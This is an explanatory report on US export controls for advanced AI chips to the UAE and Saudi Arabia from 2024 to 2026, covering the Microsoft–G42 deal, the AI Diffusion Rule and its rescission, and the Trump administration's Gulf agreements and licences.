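Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The White House was closely involved in the deal, and GZERO Media wrote that the White House did not often play "corporate dealmaker". As part of the deal, G42 gave the US government stricter assurances about cutting off China. *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*, a New York Times article from May 2025, reports that the Biden administration spent months negotiating the security terms. Microsoft would manage the chips, and G42 could sell Microsoft's services that ran on them.

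This political support did not produce quick licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee demanded an intelligence briefing on G42's Chinese ties, according to the Washington Institute, and sources in Congress and at Microsoft hinted that the company might scale back the partnership. In mid-September Microsoft was still waiting for permission to ship some components, according to a Financial Times report cited by Transformer. Smith complained that companies needed "clarity and consistency" from the government.

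One of Axios's sources said that BIS approved the licence that same month, about five months after the investment. Its reported conditions were much tighter than the general rule for the Gulf. Microsoft had to keep several groups out of the facility:

- personnel from D:5 countries;
- anyone on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations and people;
- anyone physically in China, working for the Chinese government or employed by an organisation with its headquarters there;
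- individuals under US Treasury sanctions.

The licence also prohibited using the chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. At this one site, that closed much of the gap the 2023 rule had left for remote customers. The reported terms did not mention inference, so it is unclear whether a Chinese customer could have paid to run a finished model there.

Microsoft accumulated more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, according to Fortune (2025). Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* links G42's success in those years to its security measures, which a spokesperson said were built to "meet and exceed license conditions". The measures may have helped, but Microsoft's control of the chips probably mattered more, since G42 got a very different response when it asked to run large numbers of chips itself.

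### Advance approval for data centres

The administration tried to replace some of this case-by-case bargaining with a standard procedure. On 30 September 2024 BIS announced that data centres could apply to become validated end users, a status previously available for sites in China and India. Approval covered chips and nearly everything else a centre needed, but centres in D:5 countries were not eligible.

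The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) described a demanding application. An operator normally had to list its current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with blacklisted organisations. It had to describe its physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and monitoring, and show that it would keep prohibited suppliers out of its equipment. It also had to state how much computing power each intended use required. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments would then decide on the application together.

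BIS wrote that an applicant's national government would also need to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. Much of what Washington had negotiated for Microsoft and G42 thus became part of a general procedure, so other companies and governments could see roughly what the United States would ask for.

An approved operator had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report every six months on its stock of chips, how it was using them, and who its customers were. BIS could forbid it to supply computing power above set thresholds to countries or organisations of concern. The operator could move chips between its own approved sites but could not pass them to another company in the same country.

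These reports covered how the machines were used, which the supercomputer inspections of the late 1990s did not. But the operator wrote them, so an American reviewer would still have to judge whether its description of a customer's work was true. In BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez promised to "rigorously vet applicants".

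The programme seems to have had little effect in the Gulf. BIS said it would publish the name and location of every approved centre, but Chavez found no sign of one among the Gulf projects. The voluntary programme also did not settle how large a cluster the United States would allow, which was the question that mattered most to G42.

### The 5-gigawatt proposal

In 2024 Tahnoun proposed a 5-gigawatt cluster in the UAE, and the Biden administration rejected it. The New York Times reported this in May 2025, just after President Donald Trump had announced a similar project, and the Oman Observer reprinted the article as *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?* (2025). The article's source for the proposal was one unnamed person familiar with the talks. According to the article, officials refused because they thought the cluster would send AI jobs overseas and outsource vital national-security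 infrastructure.

At 2 to 2.9 kilowatts per chip, such a cluster would hold roughly 80 to 120 times as many chips as Microsoft accumulated in the UAE under Biden. The article also reported that the administration was cautious about Emirati requests because officials feared large sales could eventually help the UAE overtake the United States in AI, and because they questioned whether an authoritarian government with strong Chinese ties should have such important technology.

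The Times's other article that month, on the proposed G42 sale, gives a different account of what the Emiratis wanted. A former Biden official said that G42 had asked for roughly 200,000 chips for its partnership with Microsoft, and at least 500,000 more by 2026 to own and operate alone. Even senior officials who favoured working with the Gulf considered this a "nonstarter".

The two requests differ in size, since 700,000 chips would need about 1.4 to 2 gigawatts, well short of the 5 gigawatts in Tahnoun's plan. The chips could have been the first phase of that plan, because the figure covered only the period to 2026, or G42 could have made a separate request. The reasons also differ. The former official's account concerns scale and ownership, and the article around it describes a fear that autocratic governments close to China would gain an edge in developing the best models, but neither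 mentions jobs.

### OpenAI's approaches to Washington

OpenAI was making a related case to the same administration. *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), the Oman Observer's reprint of a September New York Times article, draws on accounts from nine people close to the company's discussions. It reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began promoting a worldwide programme of chip factories and data centres in late 2023. The UAE would pay for many of the factories and, because it had spare electricity, host some of the data centres. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* puts the plan's cost at $7 trillion, though OpenAI denied that it had ever considered a multitrillion-dollar project.

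Altman had unusual access. The Post reported that he had made at least four fundraising trips to the UAE and was on a text-message thread with Raimondo. But some White House officials and congressional leaders feared that building this infrastructure in the UAE would give China a back door to the technology. Officials also worried that an American company wanted to build something so vital in the Middle East.

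OpenAI then changed its approach and offered to build in the United States first. At a White House meeting in September 2024, Altman presented Raimondo and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan with a plan for American data centres that would each cost $100 billion, hold 2 million chips and use 5 gigawatts. He said that AI data centres could create up to 500,000 jobs and help re-industrialise the country.

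He had not given up on the Gulf, and warned that China would work with the UAE if the United States did not. A member of Congress had already passed on to BIS a constituent's similar warning that, under its 2022 rule, foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The Trump administration later found this argument more persuasive than the Biden administration had.

### How well the account holds up

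The OpenAI article makes parts of the single-source account more believable. It was published eight months before Trump's deal, so hindsight about the Abu Dhabi campus cannot have influenced it. It reports officials' concern about putting vital infrastructure in the Gulf and shows that 5 gigawatts was a size being discussed in Washington that year. A Japanese official had laughed when OpenAI mentioned the same figure in Tokyo. None of this confirms that Tahnoun made the proposal, but such a request would have been ordinary in those conversations.

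There is less evidence for the jobs motive. Altman had told the administration that large data centres would bring jobs to the United States, so officials could easily have concluded that building one abroad would send those jobs away, but this is an inference. The security motive fits the administration's other decisions much better. The administration let an American company run a modest number of chips in the UAE under strict conditions, but balked at a far larger number under Emirati control.

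Security was also a stronger legal basis for refusing a licence than employment alone. BIS had justified the 2022 and 2023 controls by pointing to weapons, military planning and surveillance. In the 2023 rule it also cited a passage of the Export Control Reform Act under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, technology and manufacturing. An official could use that passage to argue that the largest AI clusters should stay in the United States.

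The Times mentions no licence application for the 5-gigawatt cluster, so the refusal was probably a political answer to a proposal. If so, the administration never had to set out its reasons in a formal decision, and the next administration could approve the cluster without first reversing a rule.

In September 2024 President Joe Biden and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, told their officials to draft a memorandum on AI cooperation. By October the administration was considering a cap on AI chip licences for certain countries, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios.

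## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration set worldwide limits on the export of large AI clusters a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. It exempted some buyers and capped how much computing power the rest could buy. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, so most of it never operated.

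The rule grew out of the negotiations over G42. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), Biden officials considered that deal a success, but it had taken months, and the process seemed too cumbersome to repeat country by country. Officials wanted standard terms and published limits instead.

### Three groups of countries

| Group | Countries | Terms for the most powerful AI chips |
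|---|---|---|
| 18 allies | Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand | No individual licence for local companies, or for others from the United States and the 18 allies |
| Middle group | Nearly everyone else, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland | Licence required, up to a national limit, with separate terms for small orders and approved operators |
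| Embargoed countries | China and the rest of group D:5, plus Macau | Licence required and normally refused, as before |

BIS chose the 18 allies because their governments had measures against diversion and because their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests. The exemption for allies depended on a company's home country as well as where it was building, so an Emirati company building in France could not use it.

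Buyers in the allied countries also had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced closed models.

The Diffusion Rule capped the total computing power that a country could import, whereas President Clinton's tiers had limited the speed of each computer. CNAS (2025) called these caps, which applied to most of the world, unprecedented.

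### Limits for the middle group

Each country in the middle group had a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converts this to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. The allocation equals about 22,000 of the newer B200 chips, at 36,000 TPP each. Chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the allocation.

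BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its allocation, and then refuse them. A government could increase its allocation by up to 100 per cent if it gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips. Each application had to include a firm purchase order, and licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four, presumably so that companies could not reserve computing power they didn't need.

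A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s or 750 B200s. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get more by ordering through several subsidiaries. These shipments did not count towards the national allocation, which covered only licensed chips. A separate licence exception let private companies, including server assemblers, receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them.

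### Approved data-centre operators

The rule split the validated-end-user programme for data centres, which BIS had created the previous September, into two kinds of approval.

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for universal status. A single approval let them build in almost any country outside D:5 and Macau, within these limits:

- no more than 25 per cent of the company's AI computing power could be outside the United States and the 18 allies;
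- no more than 7 per cent could be in any one country outside that group;
- a US company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

National status covered one company in one country and was open to companies from anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own full ceiling. That ceiling rose from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, neither kind of approved operator counted against the host country's allocation.

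BIS set the national ceilings to lag about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced training to require. That forecast seems to have been accurate. In December 2025, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated 100,000 chips for OpenAI's Abilene site, which come to about 3.6 billion TPP at the B200's rating. The ceiling for a nationally approved company would have passed that level in the last quarter of 2026.

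### Security conditions

Both kinds of operator had to meet detailed security standards. The main ones required them to:

- follow the US government's security standards for highly sensitive cloud systems, with a yearly outside assessment;
- have no windows in server areas, and either patrol the site around the clock or use an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time;
- vet staff, and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, intelligence services or armed forces of a D:5 country;
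- stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from D:5 companies;
- protect chips in transit, and report thefts or tampering within 30 days.

Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could prove that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. The operator could not use the chips to support human rights abuses, including unlawful surveillance. The twice-yearly reports and on-site reviews from the 2024 programme continued.

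Even the operator of an approved cluster needed separate permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and the 18 allies, or to rent out computing power for such training to a company from outside that group. It could still rent out chips for inference. BIS said it would prohibit inference rentals only if it did the same for data centres in the United States. The rule therefore left Chinese companies some legal ways to use American chips remotely, though not for military or intelligence work.

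### Model weights

The rule was the first to control the export of AI model weights. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a model that had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, unless the developer had published them. BIS used the amount of computation as a rough measure of a model's abilities. No existing model reached the threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

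BIS would presume denial of licences to send the model weights to recipients from outside the United States and the 18 allies. It argued that one theft could be irreversible, because a thief could copy the weights and send them anywhere. Companies from the United States and allied countries could store weights in most of the world without a licence if the data centre met the security standards. The control also covered weights that a foreign company produced abroad using restricted American chips. People in other countries could still use the models over the internet.

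The threshold could also rise without a new rule. BIS exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. A strong open release, even from a Chinese developer, would therefore have loosened the control for everyone.

### Example: a cluster of 100,000 chips

A cluster of 100,000 chips in a middle-group country would have a TPP of about 1.58 billion with H100s, 3.6 billion with B200s or 5.4 billion with B300s. The table converts the rule's main limits into numbers of H100s and B200s.

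| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one buyer for one year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Licences, whole country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Licences after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| One nationally approved company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| One nationally approved company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 119,000 |
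| One nationally approved company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 141,000 |

A domestic firm without approval could not build a cluster of 100,000 H100s under the ordinary allocation. If its government obtained the full increase, the cluster would just about fit, but it would use up the country's allocation for three years. The same number of B200s would exceed even the increased allocation.

A domestic firm with national approval could have had 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 100,000 B200s by the end of 2026, but no ceiling that BIS had published would have allowed it 100,000 B300s. The firm's government would also have needed an arrangement with the United States, which either side could end.

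To keep 100,000 chips within the 7 per cent limit, a US cloud company with universal status would need about 1.43 million of the same chips worldwide, including those 100,000. At least 714,000 would have to be in the United States, and no more than 357,000 could be in middle-group and embargoed countries combined. A smaller US company could instead apply for national status and get the same ceiling as a domestic firm.

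Neither the domestic firm nor the US company could train the most advanced closed models there without further permission, although the cluster would be powerful enough. At their theoretical 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, so they would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about six days. At a third of that speed, they would take less than three weeks. BIS would have had to rely on the operator's honesty and its own audits to enforce the ban.

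The Emirati requests of 2024 far exceeded these limits. G42 reportedly wanted to own 500,000 chips by 2026. Even if all of them had been H100s, their total TPP would have been 7.9 billion, nearly twice the ceiling for an approved company at the end of 2026. A full 5-gigawatt cluster of B200s would have had 12 to 18 times the TPP allowed by the 2027 ceiling.

### The case for the rule

BIS was trying to reconcile three aims. It wanted to reduce the risk, which it thought existed even in allied countries, that hostile states would steal or divert chips and models. It also wanted people elsewhere to benefit from AI, which meant trustworthy foreign companies needed large numbers of chips. And it accepted that American developers might have to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

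BIS sought to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, and to offer other countries more chips in return for security commitments. It also hoped that delaying the spread of the most advanced technology would give the government time to study the risks of each generation of models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'* quotes a White House statement that "it is essential that we do not offshore this critical technology".

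That statement mentioned economic strength as well as national security, but BIS's published reasons did not include American jobs. Those reasons are closer to the security motive reported for refusing Tahnoun's 5-gigawatt proposal than to the employment motive.

The rule's central assumption was that advanced AI requires a great deal of computing power. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, a submission from a think tank that favours steering AI's spread through chip controls, argued that computing power was a bottleneck for every major AI company in both developing and deploying models. But the Chinese company DeepSeek was then releasing competitive, low-cost open models, which Rhodium Group considered as important to the AI competition as the rule. More efficient training would let a country do more within its allocation. A larger cluster would still be useful,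 since its owner could apply the same savings to a bigger model or serve more users.

### Objections from industry

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia made more money selling chips abroad than in the United States. Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret (Fortune, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration*, 2025). Nvidia also argued that American computing had succeeded because the government did not dictate how companies designed and sold mainstream computers.

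The complaint about secrecy is partly fair. BIS issued the rule without first proposing it publicly, which the law allowed, and invited comments only afterwards. But drafts had leaked, and Nvidia and Oracle had lobbied hard against the rule before it came out, so they clearly knew a good deal about it.

Oracle called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea" and wanted the United States to "flood the zone" with its technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the industry opposed the rule because it thought that if American suppliers imposed caps and paperwork on most of the world, countries would turn to Chinese companies such as Huawei, and the United States would lose sales and influence.

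Biden officials replied that China had few chips to sell. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling in and stockpiling Western ones. This answer was strong in 2025, when buyers had no comparable alternative, but weaker in the long term, because China could eventually make enough chips to export, and countries that resented the caps would then have a reason to switch. Critics were also concerned that the rule would speed up China's efforts to become self-reliant, according to the introduction to a Lawfare discussion held two days after the announcement.

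The rule affected American companies differently. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* said that it arguably made foreign expansion easier for Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Its percentage limits let companies that already owned the most chips place the most abroad, which may help explain why Oracle objected so strongly. Yet Microsoft had lobbied against the rule, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune, so even a likely beneficiary seems to have preferred fewer restrictions.

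### Objections from other governments

The middle group included 16 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32. A Polish company therefore faced limits that a German one did not, although both countries belonged to the EU and NATO. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

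India was also in the middle group. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence institute, notes that these countries could negotiate larger allocations, depending on how closely they aligned their security and export controls with those of the United States. Officials in Washington designed the system to encourage this alignment, but a government that valued its independence could see the terms as coercion. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, warned that middle-group countries might together develop a "Third Way", with AI technology good enough to make them somewhat independent of the United States.

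Supporters could reply that the caps would affect few countries in practice. Most had no plans for a cluster of 50,000 advanced chips, and their companies could still buy small quantities or use American AI services. But a government might resent the lower status of the middle group even if it never reached its allocation. BIS could have reduced this resentment with little downside by moving the middle group's EU and NATO members into the allied group, though it would then have had to trust their controls against diversion.

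The rule also had political support in the United States. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, praised its approach in the Wall Street Journal. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration to issue it.

### The decision not to enforce it

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The reaction abroad clearly supported the diplomatic complaint, but the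 harm to innovation was a prediction, since companies had never had to comply with the caps.

BIS promised a replacement but gave no date or details. On the same day it issued three guidance documents, covering the use of advanced chips to train AI models, ways to prevent diversion, and the legal risks of using China's own advanced chips (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025).

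Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the rule's text remained in the regulations after the announcement because BIS had not published a formal repeal. BIS did not publish one until November 2026. Morrison Foerster found that, in the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, especially where it had restated earlier BIS guidance.

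The main licence requirements from before 2025 stayed in force. Exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, to the countries that BIS had added in October 2023, and to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever those companies operated. Exports to most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore, which the Diffusion Rule would have covered, again needed no licence. Exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed one, but BIS no longer had a published limit on how many chips it could approve for those two countries.

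## The Gulf agreements of 2025

President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in the same week that the Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule. In Saudi Arabia, American companies announced large chip sales to HUMAIN. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus, a size that the Biden administration had reportedly refused a year earlier. After these agreements, Nvidia still needed export licences to ship its best chips to either country.

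### The Abu Dhabi campus

The two governments called their agreement the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its text, in the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. The United States promised to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a 1-gigawatt data centre as the first part of the campus, while meeting "robust US security standards". The governments also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days. The text does not specify how many chips the UAE could buy, when it would get them or what the security standards were.

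According to the US Commerce Department's press release of 15 May, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus on 10 square miles of land, with nuclear, solar and gas power, and run it in partnership with several American companies. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for fast service. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres and that the agreement contained "strong security guarantees".

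According to the same release, the computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The release does not specify who would approve the other providers or whether G42 could be one of them. That matters because, according to press reports, G42 was to receive a fifth of the chips.

The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and the partners planned to open it in 2026 with about 100,000 GB300 chips. Chavez found that in October 2025 Stargate UAE had no public equivalent of the binding security agreement in Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42. That agreement included a joint compliance committee, financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft could enforce it outside the Emirati courts.

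### The reported chip numbers

The best-known figures come from two anonymous sources cited in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025). They said a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that might build data centres in the UAE. The sources warned that these terms could change, and the governments had not yet defined an "advanced" chip.

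Bloomberg and the New York Times reported similar numbers that week, so the draft was probably real. But no official text confirmed it, and the numbers look more like an upper limit than a delivery schedule. At 2 to 2.9 kilowatts per chip, 1.5 million chips would need 3 to 4.4 gigawatts, so the UAE would have had to build most of the campus by the end of 2027. Just Security cites an average of about 22 months to connect a single 100-megawatt data centre there, although a developer can build several at once.

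G42's own share, 300,000 chips over three years, was also very large by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. If all the chips were B300s, they would have a total TPP of 16.2 billion, about three times the 2027 ceiling for an approved company and 20 times the ordinary allocation for a whole country. Reuters described G42's share as three or four times what the Biden rules would have made available to the UAE, so Reuters seems to have used the company ceiling for comparison. The same 300,000 chips would equal about a million H100s, the bottom of the 1 million to 1.5 million range that Bloomberg gave in Fortune.

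The 2025 draft shows that the Trump administration was willing to accept more chips in the UAE than G42 had reportedly requested in 2024, but with a much smaller share under Emirati ownership. Biden officials had turned down the 2024 request, which was for roughly 700,000 chips, most of which G42 would have owned. Under the draft, G42 would have had 200,000 of its own by the end of 2026, while American companies could have had 800,000.

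How much that division would protect American control depended on unpublished details. The main concern in Just Security's 2025 analysis, *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, was that G42 might own the entire cluster and rent most of it to American companies. The Emirati government might then be able to take over all the chips on the site for its own project.

### The terms of matching investment

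The UAE also agreed to fund data centres in the United States. Three accounts of this condition differ on what the UAE had to do:

| Account | What counts in the UAE | What the UAE must do in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Data centres in the UAE | Invest in, build or finance data centres "at least as large and as powerful" |
| Reuters, on the draft | Each facility that G42 builds | G42 builds a similar one |
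| New York Times | Each data centre built for a US company | Give financial support to a data centre |

The first version, from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), is the only official one. It covers every data centre in the UAE but is easy to satisfy. The UAE could lend money to an American developer instead of building anything itself, and the wording does not exclude projects that would have gone ahead anyway. The fact sheet sets no deadline or penalty. Its measure is also unclear, since a site can match another in megawatts while holding older and slower chips.

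It is also unclear how much of the money was new. In March 2025 the UAE had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The White House presented the AI agreement as support for that promise, so a data centre could count towards both the agreement and the promise.

The condition still mattered because officials could withhold licences until they saw the investment. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department did this later in 2025.

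### The agreements with HUMAIN

The Saudi agreements were mainly commercial. HUMAIN had just launched, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as its chairman. Nvidia and HUMAIN planned to follow the first 18,000 GB300s with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years. Saudi officials called the planned cluster a sovereign asset for training national AI models, a more ambitious use than the regional cloud services the Commerce Department described for Abu Dhabi.

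Amazon Web Services and HUMAIN said they would jointly invest more than $5 billion in the "AI Zone" that Amazon would operate. This was in addition to the $5.3 billion that Amazon was already spending on an ordinary cloud region in Saudi Arabia. Saudi buyers also announced large purchases from AMD and Qualcomm, two other American chip designers.

HUMAIN aimed to process 7 per cent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, using 6.6 gigawatts of computing capacity. The first 18,000 chips would need about 36 to 52 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of that capacity.

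Saudi Arabia had promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, but no published term required it to match its own data centres with ones there. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no security agreement between the two governments comparable to the Acceleration Partnership. Oversight of the Saudi projects depended on ordinary export licences, Saudi rules and the companies' own compliance systems.

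### Why Trump's advisers reversed the earlier refusal

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser for AI, negotiated the agreements in the Gulf. Both had been venture capitalists. The New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also took part in talks during the trip.

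A senior official told the Times that Trump's advisers had worried that the UAE might try Chinese alternatives if the United States kept limiting sales, because Huawei was improving its AI chips. Sacks said the United States needed "strategic partners and allies to want to build on our tech", and Krishnan said, "We want American AI to spread." Some officials also believed that the United States did not have enough power to host all the data centres the world needed.

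The Emiratis and Saudis had prepared an offer that suited this view. They argued that American companies could use the new data centres to reach customers throughout the region. They also offered guarantees that would let the United States track where the chips were and how their owners used them.

China was a reason for both decisions. Biden officials had feared that chips in the UAE would help China, while Trump's advisers feared that refusing to sell them would help Huawei. This was more a change in judgement than in the facts, since Huawei had still not exported any of its AI chips when Trump's advisers changed course. The division of the chips had changed, however, and the UAE had promised to invest in American data centres, which partly answered the Biden officials' reported concern about losing jobs.

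### Divisions within the administration

Many officials disagreed with Sacks and Krishnan. Some accused them of "freelancing" around other advisers and settling details with Gulf governments without others' support. The Times spoke to nine current and former officials who feared that the safeguards against China were inadequate, or that the world's biggest data centres would be in the Middle East by the end of the decade. One serving official said the most powerful AI training facility in 2029 could be in the UAE.

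Opponents objected to the deals for different reasons. Officials focused on China wanted stronger protection against diversion. Others thought the deals contradicted Trump's "America First" programme, which used tariffs to bring industries back to the United States. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, reportedly objected that the Emirati deal favoured OpenAI.

A 2025 Just Security analysis suggested that the critics, having lost the initial debate, might delay licences, add security conditions or try to reopen the deals. The interagency review of licence applications gave them plenty of opportunity to do so.

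### From May to November

Five sources told Reuters in June that the Emirati deal was far from complete, according to The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*. The administration had not decided what security conditions to attach to the chips or how to enforce them, and had no clear timetable. Two sources expected it to ban Chinese technology from the campus and restrict the employment of Chinese nationals there. The UAE could ask for changes, which might cause further delay.

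The doubts were mostly old. During Trump's first term, the UAE had installed Huawei's 5G mobile equipment despite American objections, and Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still active there. Officials also questioned whether the Emirati government could stop smugglers, even if it wanted to. It is unclear from the sources whether the administration had any new evidence.

BIS issued the first licences under the May agreement in October, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to TechInformed. Bloomberg reported that the UAE had first made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE*. These licences were probably for American companies operating in the UAE, since G42 didn't get approval until November.

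The order of events suggests that the Commerce Department treated the investment promise as a real condition. It is harder to tell how much of the delay was over investment and how much was over security. Just Security mentions both, and the security concerns it lists include G42's reported ties to Huawei and warnings from Congress about the UAE's relationship with China.

### The November authorisations

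On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 and HUMAIN could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The announcement came during the Saudi crown prince's visit to the United States, Business Recorder reported in *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025). The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, welcomed the decision and listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025).

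The approvals depended on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. BIS was "engaging with the companies" about these requirements and would monitor compliance, so the two sides may still have been working out details. The department did not publish the terms, and Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that Bloomberg's sources would not describe them either.

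Chavez had expected Gulf licences to exclude Chinese technology and staff, and to require detailed usage logs, audits and American inspections. The actual conditions may have been similar, but outsiders could not check. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that supported the sales, urged the department in January 2026 to publish the requirements so that companies could plan around them.

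The authorisations were small compared with the numbers under discussion:

| Comparison | Chips | 35,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| G42, reported draft, one year | 100,000 | 35% |
| G42, reported draft, 2025–27 | 300,000 | 12% |
| HUMAIN, company press release, three years | 600,000 | 6% |
| HUMAIN, first Nvidia delivery announced in May | 18,000 | 194% |
| One gigawatt of capacity | 350,000 to 500,000 | 7–10% |

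HUMAIN could therefore buy nearly twice its first planned delivery, while G42 received about a third of what it had wanted for 2025 alone, with six weeks of the year left. G42's 35,000 chips would use about 100 megawatts of a planned 5,000-megawatt campus.

The first licence for G42's own chips under Trump exceeded the Diffusion Rule's limit by only about 20 per cent, although his administration had scrapped the rule as too restrictive. At the B300's rating, the 35,000 licensed chips have a total TPP of 1.89 billion, compared with the rule's end-of-2025 ceiling of 1.58 billion for an approved company. G42 would first have had to win that approval, which was far from certain given its history with Chinese companies.

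Under the Diffusion Rule, a company would have known its ceiling for each quarter through 2027. After November 2025, by contrast, G42 and HUMAIN had to negotiate for each further batch of chips, and the Commerce Department promised only to "continue to support" exports to their countries. This gave the administration more leverage over the buyers but made a gigawatt-scale project hard to plan. By July 2026, G42 had received only the first batch of its chips.

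### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm belonging to the Trump and Witkoff families. Tahnoun chaired G42, the company that would benefit most directly from the Emirati agreement. Steve Witkoff was Trump's Middle East envoy.

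Eric Trump signed the $500 million deal four days before his father's inauguration. According to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026), $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was to go to entities linked to the Witkoffs. The Journal relied on company documents and people familiar with the deal, and World Liberty spokesman David Wachsman confirmed that the transaction took place.

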